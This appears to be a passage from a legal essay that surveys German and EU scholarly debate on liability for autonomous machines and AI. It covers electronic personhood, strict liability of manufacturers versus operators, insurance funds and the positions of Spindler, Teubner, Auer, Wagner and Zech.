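This is a good argument against simply copying the car keeper's liability for all software, but it is much less convincing for physical injuries. The self-driving car that hit the roofer was a dangerous object, and its software also made a wrong decision. The roofer's leg is broken whichever way we describe the accident, and Spindler's reasons for continuing to hold the keeper strictly liable still apply.

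Teubner also probably does not need to give machines legal capacity to reach his result. He says that only something with legal capacity can be a helper. But Wendehorst, who rejects electronic personhood, thinks the better arguments favour applying the rules on helpers to highly autonomous machines, so that a bank would answer for its credit-checking software as it does for its employees.

Spindler came close to Teubner's result when he accepted that a machine can be an assistant under section 831. Without the defence for careful operators, which Katzenmeier would abolish, the operator would have to pay for the machine's unlawful acts, as Teubner wants, without the machine gaining any legal capacity.

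Hawighorst counts Jan-Erik Schirmer's 2016 article on robots with legal capacity among the writings that, like Teubner's, favour a new status. According to Zech, Schirmer also supported strict liability for operators, so he evidently thought a legislator could adopt both. Linardatos (2021) goes furthest, drafting a statute for artificial legal persons in *Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht*, with a register, state approval and a liability fund. Linardatos's bibliography of the dispute lists three contributions by Spindler, from 2014, 2015 and 2016, all among the shorter statements. Spindler's opponents have worked out their position in far more detail than he did.

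Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, replied to Teubner on the day his essay appeared. She considers partial legal capacity for software agents neither necessary nor suitable. Teubner had compared the agents to companies, which he regards as chains of communication to which society attributes actions. Auer answers that communicating does not make something a legal person, since ecosystems could also be said to communicate. She would rather see legal capacity for forests, ponds and mudflats. She also argues that liability for a collective process does not depend on legal status, since a manufacturer is liable for a defective product whatever legal form its business takes.

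Auer's most original objection is that the threat of liability does not deter software. A human representative who signs a contract without authority may have to pay for it personally, which is a reason not to sign. If a company doesn't want its purchasing software to spend more than €10,000, it can program that limit instead of relying on liability. Auer extends the point to helpers. An employer who has paid for an employee's mistake may try to recover the money from the employee, but that prospect would not make a machine behave any better.

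This seems right for representatives. For helpers, Linardatos makes the good reply that recovering money from the helper matters little and that the rule does not depend on the helper having human-like incentives. A hospital that must pay for its surgical robot's mistakes still has a reason to buy a better robot.

Auer also denies that an uncompensated loss is a problem in itself. Under German law, people normally bear their own accidental losses, and she thinks most harm goes uncompensated without anyone finding this scandalous. Katzenmeier similarly calls the term "liability gap" misleading because it suggests that every loss must have a debtor. He also quotes Teubner, who calls that principle "merciless".

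Auer is right that the broken wrist alone does not show that the café owner should pay, but there are other reasons for liability. The owner chose to send a robot through the crowd and saves a waiter's wages by doing so, while the pedestrian gets nothing. Auer herself expects courts to develop stricter duties of care and to allocate the burden of proof according to who controls which risk. That would help many victims, but not those injured by a machine whose operator met even the stricter duties.

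Wendehorst thinks such victims are rarer than people fear. If a robot mower runs over a child's foot, the operator is usually liable already, because nobody may use a dangerous and unpredictable machine near children's feet. She thinks the real gaps concern networked devices whose faults are hard to trace, software updates, and new kinds of harm such as loss of privacy. Her argument works well for machines with blades, but less well for a slow delivery robot on a pavement. Such a robot seems harmless until it has learned to pass behind people, so it is less obvious that using it was careless.

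Spindler seems to have agreed with Teubner that there is a liability gap, and with Auer that creating a new legal person is the wrong way to close it.

### Whether an electronic person would protect victims

Gerhard Wagner, a professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, argues in Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* that the electronic person would shield manufacturers and users from liability, much as a company protects its shareholders and managers. He thinks it would hinder compensation, although the Parliament presented it as a way to compensate people.

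Suppose a robot that cleans the outside of office buildings drops a bracket on a cyclist. Her care and lost earnings will total €500,000. The robot is an electronic person with €100,000 of insurance cover and no other assets. If she can claim only from the robot, she receives €100,000 and must cover the remaining €400,000 herself.

Limiting the manufacturer's liability also makes the accident more likely. A manufacturer that expects to owe €500,000 for the accident would spend €200,000 on better sensors for the whole fleet if they would prevent it. If the accident can cost it at most €100,000, through insurance premiums or payments into a fund, it saves €100,000 by leaving the robots as they are.

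The result depends on whether the electronic person replaces the other debtors or joins them, which the Parliament did not specify. Linardatos insists that his artificial person must not become a way to shield individuals from liability, and Hawighorst heads her discussion of the point "(No) danger of abuse". If the cyclist keeps her claims against the manufacturer and the operator, the €100,000 adds to what she has now. As under existing law, she can pursue the other €400,000 only if she can show a defect or carelessness.

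Wagner also objects even to a well-funded electronic person, because its money would have to come from the manufacturer or the operator. *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (Wagner 2022) therefore calls the electronic person "a mere conduit" between them and the victim. A legislator who wants manufacturers to pay can make them liable and require them to insure. If there is a good reason to limit what they owe, the legislator can set a cap openly, as German law does for car keepers, instead of concealing it by creating a new kind of legal person.

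This seems to be the best reason for Spindler's conclusion, whether or not he relied on it himself. It shows that legislators can get the same benefits more simply without creating an electronic person, though it does not prove that creating one would necessarily harm victims.

Wagner allows one exception. His argument assumes that manufacturers sell robots as closed packages of hardware and software, but a farmer might buy a chassis from one firm, download navigation software from another and fit a camera from a third. If the machine then ran into a walker, each supplier could blame the others. Wagner thinks it would be unacceptable to make the walker find out which part failed. An electronic person could serve as a single point of contact in such cases. Its insurer would pay the walker and then have to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Linardatos similarly values his artificial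 person because it would ease problems of proof and could automatically calculate how much each participant owes the fund.

Yet if the farmer were strictly liable and insured, like Spindler's car keeper, the walker would have a single point of contact without a new legal person. An electronic person would have an advantage only if nobody could identify the operator, or if the legislator did not want to burden a private individual who built the machine at home.

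Wendehorst objects that, if a machine must have its own assets, a new type of German limited liability company (GmbH), an "e-GmbH", would be a more natural choice. She expects strict liability and compulsory insurance to achieve the desired results much more easily. She also objects that treating machines like humans, even in a few respects, would encourage ethically dubious confusion. This is a reason to avoid the word "person", but a weaker reason to reject the status itself, since few people confuse a GmbH with a human being.

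The open letter of April 2018 asked the European Commission to discard the idea of electronic personhood on technical, legal and ethical grounds. Its signatories described themselves as experts in artificial intelligence and robotics. According to Pagallo's *Apples, oranges, robots* (2018), they ruled out three possible models for a robot's legal status: the human being, the company and the Anglo-Saxon trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. The Commission did not mention electronic personhood when it presented its approach to AI on 25 April.

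Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar at the University of Turin, thinks both sides have confused legal personhood with the ability to make contracts. A machine may be able to conclude contracts that create rights and duties for its owner without being a legal person. He points to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let his slave manage. The slave could trade with it, and people who dealt with him could claim up to the fund's value, but he had no legal capacity. Pagallo wants to protect people who do business with robots without letting a robot's decisions ruin its owner. He thinks whether such a status would be useful is an empirical question, and he recommends legal experiments, such as the special zones that Japan has set up for robots.

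A limited fund is easier to defend for contracts than for accidents. A supplier who learns that an AI purchasing agent is backed by only €100,000 can refuse a larger order or ask for a guarantee. A cyclist injured by a cleaning robot has no chance to check the robot's finances before the accident.

### Whether the manufacturer or the operator should pay first

Wagner and Spindler agreed that robots should not themselves owe damages, but they started from different parties. Wagner started from the manufacturer because it is the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent accidents at the lowest cost. All cars of a given model run the same software, which the manufacturer writes and can change through updates, while the person in the car has become a passenger. Wagner saw no more reason to make users pay for an autonomous car's accidents than to make bus passengers pay for the bus driver's.

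Wagner accepts that strict liability would give operators one useful incentive, to use the machine less. But manufacturers could achieve this too, for instance by charging per kilometre. If operators paid first, then claimed the money back from manufacturers, the extra round of claims would waste money. Users would still be liable for their own carelessness. Wagner does not dispute that existing strict liability rules, such as the one for car keepers, continue to apply, but he opposes extending them to operators of AI systems in general.

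Existing product liability falls short of what Wagner wants because the victim must show a defect, and in practice this leads courts to ask much the same questions as in a negligence case. Comparing software with a human driver is misleading, since software avoids many human errors and makes others that no human would make. But if courts compare it with other software, only the best program on the market may count as free of defects, and every competitor would have to pay for all the accidents its own software causes. Wagner doubts that fair competition could survive this.

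Linardatos gives more weight to how much people use their machines. Although he drafted a statute on artificial persons, he wants humans to remain liable, and he proposes strict liability for users as a fallback where no special rule applies.

Zech's approach is more flexible than Wagner's because he looks at who controls the risk in each case. Control moves from drivers to programmers when a car drives itself, but it can move back toward the operator when a machine learns while in use. A café owner who uses one delivery robot as it comes can hardly influence how it behaves. But a logistics company that trains 300 of them on its own routes may know more about how its robots behave than the manufacturer does, in which case Wagner's reason for targeting the manufacturer applies to the company instead.

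Zech also defends strict liability because it uses private knowledge. In a negligence case, a judge has to decide what precautions were necessary, although the developers know far more about a new technology. Under strict liability, the liable party must judge whether the benefits outweigh the risk, and has a reason to make the technology safer. Critics object that nobody can respond to an unknown danger. Zech answers that people can at least see that a new technology may have unknown dangers, and can decide how much of that risk to take. He wants liability to have clear conditions and caps so that firms can calculate what they might owe.

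Spindler's position in this dispute is not entirely clear. He doubted that manufacturers alone control such systems, and he kept the car keeper strictly liable. But Zech lists Spindler's 2019 chapter among the proposals for strict liability of manufacturers, while the volume's editors cite it for strict liability of operators. Most likely, Spindler considered strict liability for both manufacturers and operators. If so, he differed from Wagner mainly about whom the victim should be able to claim against first and without proving a defect.

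The operator is often the better choice for that purpose, for the same practical reasons that favour the car keeper. Wagner's objection about wasted costs is serious where the manufacturer is easy to identify and clearly at fault, but weaker where the cause is disputed, because someone then has to pay for an investigation anyway.

Networks create a problem for both solutions. If a car crashes because a distant company sent it false traffic data, making the keeper or carmaker pay does nothing to improve the data. Zech cites Spindler's 2019 chapter when he warns of such misplaced incentives. In the long term, Zech would consider a statutory insurance for AI accidents, modelled on German insurance for accidents at work. Victims would have to show only that a covered type of system caused the harm, and manufacturers and professional operators would pay contributions according to risk. Teubner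 starts from the opposite position but proposes something similar. He concedes that legal personality no longer works when many algorithms are intertwined, and suggests risk pools whose compulsory members would be liable together.

### What the expert bodies decided

The EU's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies rejected the electronic person in its 2019 report. Katzenmeier also cites the group for reversing the burden of proof on product defects and for comparing an AI system with similar systems instead of with a human. Spindler was probably a member, since the group's name and date match those of the expert group he joined in 2018 or 2019. If so, the report is partly his own work and is not independent support for his view.

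The 2022 Juristentag in Bonn, for which Zech wrote the expert opinion, is better evidence of what other German lawyers thought. Its civil law section rejected the electronic person in resolution 16. Resolution 6 favoured strict liability, and several others supported a model similar to the one for road accidents, in which victims can claim compensation from the operator. Katzenmeier lists resolution 8 alongside authors who would apply section 278 to machines. The congress seems to have accepted Teubner's answer to the problem of digital helpers while rejecting the legal status he considered necessary for it.

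On who should be liable, the congress was closer to Spindler than to Wagner, but European legislation moved toward Wagner's position. In 2020 the Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk systems. Two years later the Commission concentrated on manufacturers instead, which Wagner welcomed "emphatically and without reservations".

German scholars continue to discuss the electronic person. Hawighorst, who considers literature up to July 2025, still sees one camp that regards electronic personhood as an opportunity to solve legal problems and another that fears for humanity's supremacy. She suspects that the truth lies in between. Wagner fits neither camp because he objects to the financial consequences rather than to any loss of human status.

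Hawighorst treats legal personality as something that legislators confer, and devotes much of her book to whether conferring it on AI would be useful. She asks whether an electronic person is necessary for contracts, contractual liability and accidents, taking each separately. She also discusses how one would work in practice, including when it would start and cease to exist, which humans would represent it and where its money would come from.
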